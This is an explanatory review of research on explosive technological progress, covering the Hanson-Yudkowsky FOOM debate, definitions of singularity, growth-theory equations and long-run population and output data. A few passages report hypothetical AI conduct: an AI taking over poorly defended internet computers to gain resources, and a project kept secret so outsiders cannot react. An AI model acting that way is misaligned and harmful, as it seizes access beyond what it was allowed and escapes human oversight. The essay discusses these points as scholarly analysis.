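# Research on sudden and explosive technological progress, and how to find it

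## What FOOM means, and what to look for in its place

Technological progress is sudden or explosive when a technology, an industry or a whole economy breaks with its previous pace. Several academic fields study such breaks. Growth economists build models in which output grows steadily or, less often, speeds up, and compare them with long-run data on population and production. Innovation scholars study how individual industries change when a new design makes the old one obsolete. Historians of technology argue over how sudden the Industrial Revolution was, and futures researchers help governments and firms prepare for events that few people expect.

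People who worry about artificial intelligence say that an AI system might "go FOOM", meaning that it might improve itself to superhuman ability very quickly. Almost no academic field uses the word, so a search for it turns up blog posts and misses most of the relevant research. The word also covers several different claims, and findings about one may not apply to another.

### From von Neumann to the debate of 2008

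The idea is half a century older than the word. In a 1958 tribute to his colleague John von Neumann, the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation they had about the accelerating progress of technology. He wrote that humanity seemed to be nearing an "essential singularity", after which life could no longer go on in its familiar form. Anders Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* (2010) sets this passage beside one that the statistician I. J. Good published in 1965, which was about machines rather than technology in general. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that such a machine could design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. This process, in which AI systems help to build better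 AI systems, which then help to build the next, is now called recursive self-improvement.

Sandberg credits the term "technological singularity" to a 1993 essay by Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer. Vinge already used it in more than one sense. In one, rapid change or the arrival of smarter-than-human minds would make the future impossible for us to predict.

The term FOOM came into use in late 2008, when Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI, debated for weeks on the blog *Overcoming Bias* whether a generally intelligent AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts. According to AISafety.info, a website of introductory articles on AI safety, the word is mostly associated with this debate and may imitate the sound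 of a substance expanding in an instant. It is not an acronym, though some readers took it for one.

Hanson opened his November 2008 post "AI Go Foom" by restating his opponent's argument as he understood it. In this argument, a machine can rewrite all its source code and redesign its hardware, while people mostly change themselves only by thinking new thoughts. A mind that works on itself may improve slowly while it is dumb, but it speeds up as it gets smarter. Whatever grows faster wins in the end, however far behind it starts. With a large enough advantage in growth rate, a single computer could go within days from below human intelligence to being smart enough to take over the world.

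Yudkowsky's own version was based on feedback. His December 2008 post *Hard Takeoff* used the analogy of a bond, whose returns grow in a straight line if the owner spends the interest but compound if the owner reinvests it. Human brains have improved technology for millennia without redesigning themselves, whereas an AI that rewrites its own algorithms would be reinvesting its improvements. He argued that this process should either peter out quickly or "go FOOM", because only a finely tuned law of diminishing returns would keep it at a pace comfortable for humans.

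A reader objected under the post that compound growth has no such dividing line, since the rate can take any value. The objection holds for the equation Yudkowsky wrote down, because money earning 2% a year also compounds, but its growth isn't explosive. Yudkowsky's either-or conclusion needs a further premise, that the returns from self-improvement will be either clearly too small to sustain the process or clearly more than enough. Hanson, an economist, made the similar point that feedback loops are common, and that a real foom requires a loop much stronger than everything that works against it.

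### Nine meanings of "technological singularity"

By 2010 the older term, "singularity", had so many meanings that some critics wanted to drop it. Sandberg sorted them into nine, each with a letter. Because he was interested in models of growth, he picked out those that involve growth in technological or cognitive capability.

| | Meaning | Does it concern growth? |
|---|---|---|
| A | Accelerating change: technology grows exponentially or faster, and the economy and society change with it | Yes |
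| B | Self-improving technology: better technology speeds up the development of still better technology | Yes |
| C | Intelligence explosion: smarter systems improve themselves in a strong feedback loop | Yes |
| D | Emergence of superintelligence | No |
| E | Prediction horizon: nobody can foresee the future beyond a certain point | No |
| F | Phase transition: a shift to a new form of organisation, such as artificial minds succeeding humanity | No |
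| G | Complexity disaster: growing interconnection raises both payoffs and instability, until a crisis forces different dynamics | Yes |
| H | Inflexion point: growth follows an S-shaped curve, and the singularity is the moment when it stops accelerating | Partly |
| I | Infinite progress: some field advances faster and faster, until its speed becomes infinite at a finite date | In form, though few if any people think it plausible |

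Sandberg does not include infinite progress, the last row, among the meanings he sets out to study, but he attaches its letter to some of the growth models he reviews because their equations reach infinity at a finite date. He complains that the word "singularity" has misled people into assuming that the thesis requires a mathematical infinity, and that they dismiss the whole subject because they see none in nature. Such a model can fit the present and the near future well and still fail before that date, when some factor it left out becomes dominant.

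The rows marked "no" are worth keeping separate from the rest because superintelligence could arrive without any acceleration. Sandberg illustrates this with a sketch from Yudkowsky, in which human intelligence stays constant while machine intelligence rises in a straight line from a very low start. Observers barely notice differences far below the human level but notice small ones close to it. The machines therefore seem stuck for years, then surprise everyone by passing through and beyond the narrow human range, even though their growth rate never rose.

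Two more questions apply to all nine senses. The first is whether the change happens to one entity or a small group, or to the whole economy. The second is whether "fast" refers to the timescale of computers, hardware development, human lives or history. Much of the disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky was about the first question. According to AISafety.info, both expect very fast change in the end, but Yudkowsky expects it to be sudden and local, while Hanson expects it to be more gradual and spread out.

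### Four claims about speed

Three mathematical terms come up constantly in this literature. Growth is exponential when the percentage rate stays constant, so the doubling time does too. At 7% a year, for instance, a quantity doubles about every ten years. Growth is superexponential when the percentage rate keeps rising. Hyperbolic growth is a kind of superexponential growth whose curve, if extended, reaches infinity at a finite date. For example, if a quantity doubles in eight years, then in four, then in two, with each doubling taking half as long as the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into sixteen years. Some superexponential curves soon reach absurdly large values but stay finite at every date, such as when the growth rate itself doubles every year, from 10% to 20% to 40%.

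Using these terms, we can divide "FOOM" into four claims. As an example, we can use a hypothetical performance index that stands at 100 and has grown by 10% a year since records began.

- **A jump above trend.** The index goes 100, 110, 121, then 242 where the trend predicted 133, and afterwards grows by 10% a year as before.
- **A lasting change of growth rate.** After 121 the index grows by 40% a year for good: 169, 237, 332.
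- **A growth rate that keeps rising.** The index grows by 10%, 20%, 40% and 80% in successive years: 100, 110, 132, 185, 333.
- **A rise that is fast but continuous.** The index grows by 1% a day, which multiplies it by 38 within a year, though no day differs noticeably from the day before.

Forecasters call a jump of this kind a discontinuity. In the example, about seven years of ordinary progress happen in one year, which changes the level but not the rate of progress afterwards. Distinguishing such a jump from a lasting change of rate requires data from after the break, so an observer may be unable to tell which it is in the year it happens. A lasting change of rate is also hard to distinguish from a continuously rising rate, because a few long periods of steady growth, each faster than the last, can look like one smooth superexponential curve when there are only a handful of data points.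 Hanson reads human history as a series of such steady periods. He counts no more than three occasions on which a burst of mutually improving tools substantially changed the growth rate of the world economy.

Unlike the other claims, fast but continuous growth depends on the timescale and on how often somebody measures it. Someone who reads the index daily sees a smooth climb, while someone who reads it each January sees a leap to 38 times last year's value and may well report a discontinuity. The growth rate can be constant or rising. AISafety.info gives the example of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who predicts what he calls a "slow takeoff". He expects hyperbolic growth without a sudden jump, and thinks an intelligence explosion very likely.

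Yudkowsky made at least three of the four claims in a single post, *Hard Takeoff*. Its main theme, recursive self-improvement, is an argument for a rising growth rate. But he also imagined an AI running on a thousand processors that would need fifty years to make the changes it had already planned. It then takes over poorly defended computers on the internet, and its resources jump by several orders of magnitude without any recursion. He expected a further break, which he called "the real FOOM", once an AI understands how to do AI theory as human researchers do. Progress would then follow a different regime. He added that he did not mean a curve that literally goes to infinity, and that he saw no way to predict the path quantitatively.

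Yudkowsky was less strict about speed than his reputation suggests. Later in the debate he wrote that his argument would still hold if FOOM took two years. Hanson answered that if the AI were visible after one year, the world might have a year to destroy it. Yudkowsky replied that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard of. So even for these two, speed mattered mainly because it affected whether anybody outside the project would have time to react.

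Usage has loosened further. According to AISafety.info, "FOOM" is now a near-synonym of "hard takeoff", which means a quick and sudden transition to superintelligence, with or without recursive self-improvement. Yudkowsky himself now thinks that people's ordinary improvements to AI may produce large enough leaps before recursive self-improvement does. Good's phrase, "intelligence explosion", has lasted better. For example, the research institute Forethought used it in the title of *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. Readers still have to find out which of the four claims a writer is making with any of these terms.

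### Why a general speedup is a different thesis

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) warned that the intelligence explosion "is not the same thesis as a general economic or technological speedup", a distinction that matters when searching the academic literature. His example was a 1998 paper by Hanson, who modelled an economy in which computers can run emulations of scanned human brains, so that capital converts freely into skilled labour. Hanson concluded that the world economy would double on a timescale of months. But nobody in the model is smarter than the smartest living human, and Hanson doesn't consider whether a smarter mind could invent a still smarter one. Sandberg (2010) had already reviewed the models of technological speedup and found hardly any of how an intelligence explosion could occur.

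Even if economists established that an economy of copyable workers doubles every few months, Good's conclusion would not yet follow. It also requires that some machines will be better than any person at designing machines, and that each gain in this ability will make possible a further gain large enough to keep the process going. FOOM in the local sense also requires that a single system or project can do all this well ahead of everyone else. Growth data alone cannot establish these three premises. Yudkowsky made the second of these, which he called the returns on cognitive reinvestment, into a research programme.

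Three scenarios in the same report show how much depends on that premise. In the "fizzle", each improvement takes so much more investment than the last that self-improvement dies out, and life goes on much as before. In the "combustion", AI gradually takes over a larger share of the world's mental work, and economic growth shifts smoothly to a higher rate. Only the "explosion" has one system racing ahead by reinvesting its gains at once, without waiting for new chip factories. Combustion would be a dramatic speedup by any economist's standard, but Yudkowsky presents it as an alternative to the intelligence explosion.

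Hanson and Yudkowsky were already disputing in 2008 whether the growth literature can help at all. Hanson thought it could. He said Yudkowsky's scenario is essentially a sudden growth speedup caused by a stronger feedback channel, and thousands of researchers had spent decades testing concepts for that kind of thing. Yudkowsky answered that those researchers' experience is entirely about humans. Farming, science and computers all brought compound returns, but people could never reinvest the proceeds in bigger or faster brains, so if that step is the decisive one, the past has no example of it.

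Hanson's example of a near miss for FOOM is the work of the computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could publicly demonstrate a mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It had a loop of self-improvement and a head start of many years, but by the early 1970s it had lost most of its funding. Hanson thought useful tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones. The case is good evidence that a feedback loop can exist and be too weak to matter. It is less useful as evidence about an AI, because Engelbart's tools assisted the designers but did not replace them. Yudkowsky attributed the team's failure to this sort of difference, in how quickly the output of a process becomes its input.

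Growth economics deals mostly with steady exponential growth, and Sandberg observed that its published models usually use equations that rule out explosive growth. The academic fields that do address the four claims have different strengths. A smaller line of work within growth economics has modelled growth rates that keep rising, while innovation studies has covered jumps in the cost or performance of particular products. Historians of technology have asked whether lasting changes in growth rate came suddenly or through fast but continuous change, and futures research has concentrated on jumps that few people saw coming.

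## How growth theory produces steady or explosive growth

A growth rate that keeps rising requires only a small change to the equation for steady growth. Let y be the size of an economy or a population. Under steady growth, y increases each year by a fixed fraction s of itself, which in the notation of calculus is dy/dt = s·y. The economist Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, starts from a more general equation, which three electrical engineers had applied to world population in 1960:

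dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

Dividing both sides by y gives the growth rate, s·y^B. If B is zero, the growth rate is always s, so growth is exponential. If B is positive, the growth rate rises as y gets larger, and if B is negative, it falls.

### A finite date for infinity

To find how y changes over time, we divide both sides by y^(1+B) and integrate. If y starts at y₀, the solution is

y^(−B) = y₀^(−B) − s·B·t

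When B is positive, the left-hand side is 1 divided by a power of y, so it is zero only if y is infinite. The right-hand side falls in a straight line and reaches zero at t = y₀^(−B)/(s·B), so y has to be infinite on that date. Growth theorists say such a model explodes.

If y starts at 1, with s = 0.01 and B = 1, then y = 1/(1 − 0.01·t), which reaches infinity in year 100. An economy that grows at a constant 1% starts out at the same pace but keeps doubling about every 69 years.

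| Year | y when B = 1 | Growth rate at that moment | y at a constant 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1% | 1 |
| 50 | 2 | 2% | 1.6 |
| 75 | 4 | 4% | 2.1 |
| 87.5 | 8 | 8% | 2.4 |
| 99 | 100 | 100% | 2.7 |
| 100 | infinite | infinite | 2.7 |

The curve looks ordinary for most of the century. Its growth rate is only 4% in year 75, but it passes 30% around year 97. Davidson (2021) calls growth in world output explosive when it exceeds 30% a year, in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. An economy could cross that threshold and then level off without output ever becoming infinite. A smaller B delays the point at which y reaches infinity but doesn't remove it. With B = 0.1, for example, y reaches infinity in year 1,000.

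### Knowledge that builds on knowledge

Growth economists often apply the same equation to technology. They write A for the level of technology, meaning how much a given amount of labour and equipment can produce, and assume that

dA/dt = g·A^φ

Here g stands for the research effort, held constant for now, and φ (phi) for the effect of existing knowledge on new discoveries. This is the earlier equation with φ in place of 1 + B, so the type of growth depends on whether φ is above or below 1.

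If φ is above 1, technology (A) reaches infinity at a finite date. If φ is exactly 1, technology grows exponentially. If φ is below 1, it keeps improving forever, but by a smaller percentage each year. For example, if A starts at 1 and g is 0.01, A takes 200 years to quadruple when φ = 0.5. When φ = 0, researchers add the same absolute amount every year, and A triples in 200 years. When φ is negative, the absolute additions also shrink, because the easy discoveries came first.

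A small change to a growth equation can determine whether growth becomes infinite in finite time. Sandberg reviews equations by the roboticist Hans Moravec in which knowledge, A, grows slightly faster than in proportion to its current level. Multiplying the growth term in the exponential equation by 1 plus the logarithm of A makes the growth rate itself grow exponentially, but A stays finite at every date. If the logarithm is squared, A becomes infinite in finite time.

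### Research that grows with output

Research effort does not stay constant in a growing economy, because a richer society can pay for more researchers and better laboratories. Suppose that effort rises in proportion to output, and output in proportion to A. The equation then gains another factor of A:

dA/dt = g·A^φ·A = g·A^(φ+1)

With φ = 0.5, the exponent is now 1.5, and technology becomes infinite in year 200. With constant effort, it would only have quadrupled by then. Discoveries still build on earlier ones as weakly as before, but each one now also funds further research. So φ below 1 rules out an explosion only if research effort doesn't depend on its own results.

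Output can feed back into research through equipment as well as through money. Sandberg describes a model in which the population is fixed, research uses capital such as machines and buildings, and investors put a constant share of output into more capital. Growth explodes if the exponents on knowledge and capital in the research equation add up to more than 1, even when each is below 1.

### Kremer's model of people and ideas

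For most of history, population was the input that grew with output. *Population Growth and Technological Change* (Kremer, 1993) models this loop in four steps.

1. **People and technology produce output from a fixed amount of land.** Output is A·p^α, where p is population and α is below 1, so twice as many people on the same land produce less than twice as much. Income per person is therefore A·p^(α−1).
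2. **Output limits population.** Kremer follows Thomas Malthus in assuming that the population grows when income per person is above a certain level and shrinks when it is below. It settles at the number of people whom the current technology can support at that level. If land accounts for a third of output, technology that is 1% better supports about 3% more people.
3. **People produce ideas.** Each person has the same chance of inventing something, however many others there are, so technology grows at the rate g·p.
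4. **The loop closes.** Population grows at 1/(1 − α) times the rate of technology, which makes its growth rate g·p/(1 − α).

In Kremer's model, the population's growth rate is therefore proportional to its size, as in the worked example with B = 1. This is because ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea leaves just as much of it for everyone else. A plough design takes the same effort to invent whether a thousand farmers use it or a million, so a larger population produces more inventions and each one benefits more people.

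One objection is that populous countries such as China and India were not the most inventive in the twentieth century. Kremer replies that countries borrow each other's technology. Belgium, for example, is rich because its people and institutions can use inventions from everywhere, though it invented few of them. He also concedes that poverty may make people less inventive, in which case a policy that raises births could reduce invention. But in his model population grows because technology has improved, so income per person stays the same and the larger population still produces more ideas.

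Kremer also considers whether knowledge could have accelerated without any contribution from the number of people. Matching the history of population would then require φ of about 4, so a doubling of technology would multiply its growth rate by eight. By Kremer's account, technology doubled in the decades after the Second World War, but its growth rate did not increase eightfold.

His other test compares places that lost contact when the sea covered the land bridges at the end of the ice age. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, then mainland Australia, then Tasmania. This is also their order by land area, and so presumably by initial population. If population made no difference, the chance of this order would be 1 in 24. The match is suggestive, but with only four cases we cannot separate the effect of population from other advantages of a large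 landmass, such as a greater variety of plants and animals to domesticate.

### How falling birth rates break the loop

Kremer notes that his simple model would produce an infinite population in finite time if birth rates never fell. His fuller version removes the infinity by dropping the assumption that population adjusts at once. Technology improves faster and faster, but people can only have children so quickly, so births eventually fail to keep up and income per person starts to rise. At high incomes people have fewer children, a shift called the demographic transition. Further improvements then raise living standards but no longer raise the number of inventors as they did before.

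Davidson dates the end of accelerating growth to about 1880. He calls an input accumulable if more output leads to more of it. Before then, labour, capital and technology were all accumulable, and doubling all three more than doubled output. Afterwards, only capital and technology were accumulable, and their combined returns were too weak for growth to keep accelerating.

Kremer shows that a change in how population grows is enough to explain both patterns. In one calculation he sets φ to 0.4 and assumes that the output of ideas rises slightly more than in proportion to population. While technology limits population, these values make the growth rate of population proportional to its size, which is the explosive case. Once population grows at a steady 1% a year, the same research equation with the same values gives technological growth of 2% a year.

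He assumes, rather than derives, the fall in births in rich societies. Unified growth theory, which the economists Oded Galor and David Weil published in 2000, tries to explain both this fall and the long stagnation before it with one model. In their model, technology improves faster as population grows. This makes education more valuable, so parents have fewer children and invest more in each. Roodman judges that the interplay of fertility, education, technology and land can account for the Malthusian era, the Industrial Revolution and the demographic transition, and that the theory is perhaps the most comprehensive of its kind.

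The theory accounts less well for what comes after. According to Davidson, theories of this type behave like ordinary models of modern growth once fertility has fallen, so they don't settle why modern growth should be steady or whether it will last. He is also wary of relying on them too much because they are complex and economists designed them to fit known history. Explaining three past eras with one mechanism is an achievement, but it doesn't show how that mechanism would work in a fourth.

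### Romer, Jones and steady growth

Modern growth theory has mostly tried to explain the steady period. In the United States, output per person has grown by about 1.7% a year on average since 1820. Two leading explanations for this steady growth differ on the value of φ.

Paul Romer's 1990 model set φ to 1. Technology then grows at a rate proportional to the number of researchers, so a constant number of researchers produces exponential growth. Permanently doubling that number would permanently double the growth rate, and a research workforce that keeps growing should make growth accelerate.

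Charles Jones pointed out in 1995 that the research workforce had in fact grown enormously while growth stayed level or declined. His model makes φ less than 1, so that each percentage improvement takes more effort than the last:

growth rate of A = a·A^(−β)·S

Here S is the number of researchers, a is a constant and β, which equals 1 − φ, measures how quickly research gets harder. For the growth rate to stay constant, S has to rise just fast enough to offset the fall in A^(−β). The long-run growth rate therefore equals the growth rate of S divided by β. A one-time doubling of the number of researchers speeds up growth temporarily and leaves technology permanently better than it would have been, but the growth rate returns to its old value. Economists call the model semi-endogenous because research drives technology inside the model, while the long-run growth rate depends on population growth,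 which is set outside it.

Davidson thinks semi-endogenous models are about 75% likely to be the right explanation of recent growth. If nothing else changes, these models imply that growth will slow rather than explode, because the United Nations expects population growth to fall this century and the number of researchers will probably grow more slowly too.

### How fast research gets harder

*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measured research productivity, the growth rate that a given number of researchers achieves, which Romer's model assumes to be constant. In its best-known case, doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

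In an earlier working paper with the same title, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) gave figures for the whole American economy. They calculated an effective number of researchers by dividing spending on research and similar investments by the wages of highly educated workers. Since the 1930s this number had risen by a factor of 23, while research productivity had fallen by a factor of 41. Research productivity halved about every 13 years, so the country had to double its research effort that often to maintain the same growth.

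National figures could mislead if researchers were spreading out over more products while the effort on each product stayed constant and as effective as before. "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" therefore also examines single products and firms. Research productivity for seed yields fell by about 5% a year, and it fell in more than 85% of the listed companies in the sample. But one of two measures for cotton improved, and some kinds of cancer research became more productive from 1975 to the mid-1980s before declining. Part of the fall may also have other causes, such as companies doing research mainly to defend their market position.

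A short comment in *Should-Read*, a series from the American think tank Equitable Growth, asks why "harder" should be judged against constant percentage growth. Bloom and colleagues partly concede this and write that a more accurate title would have asked whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. The objection is right about chips, where they estimate β at only 0.2. That makes φ 0.8, so a given research effort adds more transistors to a chip each year than it used to, though a smaller percentage. The objection doesn't hold for the economy as a whole, where they estimate β at 3.4 and φ is therefore about −2.4. At that value, even the absolute gains from a given effort have been shrinking.

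We might expect a φ this low to rule out explosive growth. Roodman argues that the conflict is "somewhat more apparent than real", because what matters is how much of the economy expands when output does. In the models of Kremer and Roodman, growth explodes if the following product is less than 1:

(1 − φ) × (the share of production due to inputs that do not grow with output)

As an illustration, Roodman assigns shares of 0.3 each to capital, population and skills, which leaves 0.1 for natural resources. The other thresholds in the table follow from the same shares if we ignore small adjustments in his full model.

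| Inputs that grow with output, besides technology | Share of the inputs that do not | Growth explodes if φ is above |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0 |
| Capital | 0.7 | −0.4 |
| Capital and skills | 0.4 | −1.5 |
| Capital, skills and population | 0.1 | −9 |

Roodman recalculated the American estimate for his model, in which research uses money rather than people, and got φ of about −3. At that value, growth explodes if population responds to output, but not if only capital and skills do. The model therefore doesn't produce explosive growth after the demographic transition, when population stops rising with output. The number of machines can grow with output, which is why economists who study AI ask what would happen if machines could do the work of people.

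The thresholds are sensitive to the input shares. In an economy like Kremer's, with no capital and a third of output due to land, explosive growth requires φ above −2, and the modern American estimate would be too low. There is also little reason to think that φ was the same in ancient farming as in twentieth-century laboratories. The research data therefore weaken the case for explosive growth, but settling it also requires knowing which inputs grow with output.

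### Why economists excluded the explosive solutions

Most of the forecasts of world output to 2100 that Davidson examined assume that technology improves at a constant rate, which rules out acceleration. Other economists have defended this assumption. Sandberg quotes a 2007 paper by Hendrik Hakenes and Andreas Irmen, who followed Robert Solow, a founder of modern growth theory, in arguing that knowledge cannot become infinite in a finite time. They added that knowledge, traced backward, can reach zero only infinitely long ago.

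With constant research effort, a φ above 1 violates the condition on the future. A φ below 1 violates the condition on the past, because knowledge traced backwards reaches zero at a finite date. Only φ = 1 meets both conditions, so Hakenes and Irmen concluded that knowledge must grow exponentially.

Sandberg rejects the inference because a growth model, like other models that reach infinity, can be useful without holding for all time. For example, the condition on the past rules out φ below 1, the case that the evidence on research productivity supports, and Sandberg says that adding population growth doesn't generally make such a model meet the condition. But a model's implications for the infinite past have little bearing on how well it describes the next hundred years.

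Roodman replies that steady growth needs a special assumption too. Modellers get it by making some input, usually technology or population, grow at a fixed rate set outside the model. In Roodman's model every input depends on output, and growth at a constant positive rate is generally impossible. Growth rates either rise without limit or sink until each input decays. He ran two simulations whose starting amounts of technology, capital and skills differed by about a third of one per cent. One economy stayed nearly static for a long time and then exploded, while the other decayed into permanent poverty.

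Davidson describes the same difficulty as a knife-edge. In 2007, the economist Jakub Growiec proved that exponential growth in a wide class of models requires some parameter to have one exact value. But the exactness matters less over short periods than over infinite ones. In the worked example with g = 0.01, setting φ to 1.01 makes technology explode only after 10,000 years, and the curve is almost indistinguishable from steady growth for the first few centuries. Two centuries of fairly constant growth therefore do not require φ to be exactly 1.

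Jones tried to explain steady growth without relying on a parameter that happens to have the right value. He traced it to population growth, which has an obvious biological basis. Roodman objects that American population growth fell from 2.9% a year in the 1820s to 0.7% in the 2010s while income per person kept growing at about the same pace. Rising research effort may partly explain this, since Bloom and colleagues found that it grew by 4.3% a year, much faster than the population. Research effort can't outgrow the population indefinitely, because the share of people doing research has an upper limit. If effort grew by only 1% a year, a β of 3.4 would imply long-run productivity growth of about 0.3%.

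The economist Pietro Peretto proposed in 2020 that market competition keeps growth steady. In his model, returns to research are high enough to cause explosive growth, but new firms keep entering and spread the research effort more thinly. Davidson finds two of the model's implications hard to believe. The number of firms would have to grow faster than the population, and a law against founding new firms would make output reach infinity in finite time. He still thinks the model is slight evidence that some market pressure of this sort exists.

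Solow was less committed to the steady state than later uses of his objection suggest. Roodman quotes him saying in 2000 that the steady state may be "a dangerous place" for growth theory to end. Roodman thinks output might rise enormously, most plausibly because of AI, before it stops following an explosive curve, or might collapse if growth destroys an input it depends on, such as natural resources. But the curve could also stop fitting early, as Kremer's did when birth rates fell and world population growth had only just reached 2% a year.

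## What long-run population and output data show

In 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, three electrical engineers at the University of Illinois, applied the explosive equation to world population in a *Science* article titled "Doomsday: Friday, 13 November, A.D. 2026". Crowding slows the growth of fruit flies in a bottle because they compete with one another. The three argued that a larger human population might instead grow faster, because people can communicate and cooperate.

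They collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and looked for the curve that came closest to them. With N for population and t for the year, they found

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The exponent is almost 1, so the curve gives a population of roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until late 2026. This population doubles each time half the remaining time passes. In growth theory notation, B is about 1, as in Kremer's model. The curve typically differed from the estimates by about 7%.

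The date had a margin of error of 5.5 years either way. IBTimes UK's *End of the World Prediction* points out that it was also von Foerster's birthday, and the choice of a Friday the 13th was probably a joke. Von Foerster and his coauthors knew that the curve also fails in the distant past, since it gives a population of one person about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe existed.

Demographers objected that a human population cannot double in less than nine months, the length of a pregnancy, according to The Week's *Why scientists in 1960s predicted world would end on Friday* (2026). The curve would have broken that limit in spring 2025, with about 120 billion people alive. So the equation was certain to fail before its final year, but it was unclear how long before. One critic, Harold Dorn, expected the forecast to set a record for "the short length of time required to demonstrate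 its unreliability".

### How the 1960 forecast failed

Dorn was wrong about the timing, since world population kept up with the curve for more than thirty years. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Predicted Humanity Would End on November 13, 2026* (2026) says that it began to fall behind around 1993, while Willms's *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* says that it was still ahead in 1994. The two lines cross at a shallow angle, so a 2% revision of the population figures would move the crossing by more than a year.

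The growth rate had started falling much earlier. It peaked at 2.1% a year in 1968, according to figures in *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020), a plain-language account of Roodman's research. (IBTimes UK gives 2.3% in 1963.) The forecast curve required only 1.7% in 1968, so population was gaining on it at the time. But the required rate passed 2.1% around 1980 and was close to 3% by 1993, while actual growth was slowing. For about 25 years after the growth rate peaked, anyone who compared only the totals would have thought the forecast was on track.

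Population growth slowed because people had fewer children. IBTimes UK lists easier access to contraception, women's education and employment, and the move to cities among the causes. Von Foerster and his co-authors had called for cutting the birth rate by about half, and SciTechDaily reports that it is now slightly less than half its 1960 level.

The curve predicted about 76 billion people by mid-2024, when the actual population was 8.2 billion. A month before the predicted date, Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026) put the population at around 8.3 billion. UA.News's *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) reported that the day passed without the predicted acceleration. The United Nations now expects the population to peak at about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s.

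The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Popular Science that von Foerster "got the picture right just as that picture ceased to be right". The failure shows that a model can fit two thousand years of data well and still be wrong about the next fifty. It doesn't settle what will happen to economic output, which can grow without more people. Roodman notes that output growth has slowed less than population growth, and he considers output the better indicator of a society's capacity to innovate.

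### Hanson's growth modes

Hanson's *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000) was the first paper to model output over millions of years. It uses a series by the economic historian Brad DeLong, with newer estimates in place of the oldest entries. The combined series has 54 figures for world output, from two million BC to the present.

He proposed that history consists of a few growth modes, each with its own constant doubling time. In the simplest version, world output is a sum of exponential terms that have all been growing from the start. A fast-growing term can be too small to notice for a long time. For example, a sector that begins at a millionth the size of a stagnant economy and doubles every 15 years will overtake it after 300 years. The growth rate of total output then rises to that of the faster sector and stays there.

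This version needed four terms, one of which has no obvious meaning. It seems to be there only because the transition to industry was slower than a plain sum allows. Hanson therefore tried another way of combining an old mode x with a new mode y:

output = (x^a + y^a)^(1/a)

If a is 1, this is the plain sum. If a is large, the economy switches abruptly to whichever mode is larger, and if a is close to 0, the transition is very gradual. Hanson estimated that a was 2.4 for the arrival of farming and 0.094 for the arrival of industry. He attributed the difference to farming competing with hunting for land and labour, whereas industry and farming helped each other.

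| Mode | Doubling time in the plain sum | Doubling time with adjustable transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 230,000 years | 224,000 years |
| Farming | 860 years | 909 years |
| Unnamed | 58 years | (not needed) |
| Industry | 15 years | 6.3 years |

Both versions had an average error below 2% by Hanson's measure. The best single hyperbolic curve had an error of 10% and reached infinity in 2004.

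Hanson then asked what the next growth mode would look like if it resembled the earlier ones. In the version of his model that he prefers, which has adjustable transitions, farming grew about 250 times faster than hunting, and industry about 140 times faster than farming. Dividing industry's doubling time of 6.3 years by these ratios gives an economy that doubles every 1.3 or 2.3 weeks. A third ratio, between the growth of hunting populations and the earlier growth of animal brains, gives 2.1 weeks. He thought the transition was likely within a century. In the abstract of a later version of the paper, he wrote of a doubling time in days but said the data suggest this only "weakly".

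The close agreement of the three numbers makes the projection look more precise than it is. There were only three transitions, and measuring one of them involves comparing brain size with economic output. The plain sum, which fits the same data almost as well, gives possible doubling times from about two and a half weeks to four years. Hanson's dates for the next transition vary even more, and some had already passed when he wrote.

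Hanson also tested both versions by fitting them to the data up to 1900 and using them to predict growth over the twentieth century. The plain sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold, and it actually grew 37-fold. His preferred version predicted only 22-fold growth, mainly because it placed the transition to industry about forty years too late.

Recent growth provides another test of the preferred version of Hanson's model, which puts the midpoint of the transition to industry in 2020. The old and new modes should contribute equally at that point, so growth should be the average of their two rates, with output doubling about every 12.5 years. According to Roodman, output took 19 years to double, from 2000 to 2019. Hanson had put the doubling time at roughly 15 years when he wrote, so growth seems to have slowed when it should have sped up under his model.

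### Roodman's model of random growth

Von Foerster and Hanson both fitted smooth curves and treated every departure from them as an error. But history doesn't work like measurement error. A plague that kills a third of the population also removes the children and inventions that those people would have produced, so its effects carry forward for centuries. Roodman built a model in which this happens. Informally, with y for world output, it is

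growth rate of y = s·y^B + δ + ε

The first term is the feedback from the economy's size to its growth. The second, δ (delta), is a constant push up or down, such as the wearing out of buildings and tools. The last, ε (epsilon), is a random shock at every instant that changes the level from which growth continues. Roodman borrowed the mathematics from finance, where economists use it to model prices that change unpredictably from moment to moment.

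The model allows B to be zero or negative, so it doesn't assume that growth accelerates. Roodman fitted it to output from 10,000 BCE to 2019. His preferred estimate of B is 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, and two standard errors either side gives a range of about 0.45 to 0.65. At 0.55, doubling output raises its growth rate by about 46%, whereas under von Foerster's curve, doubling the population doubles its growth rate.

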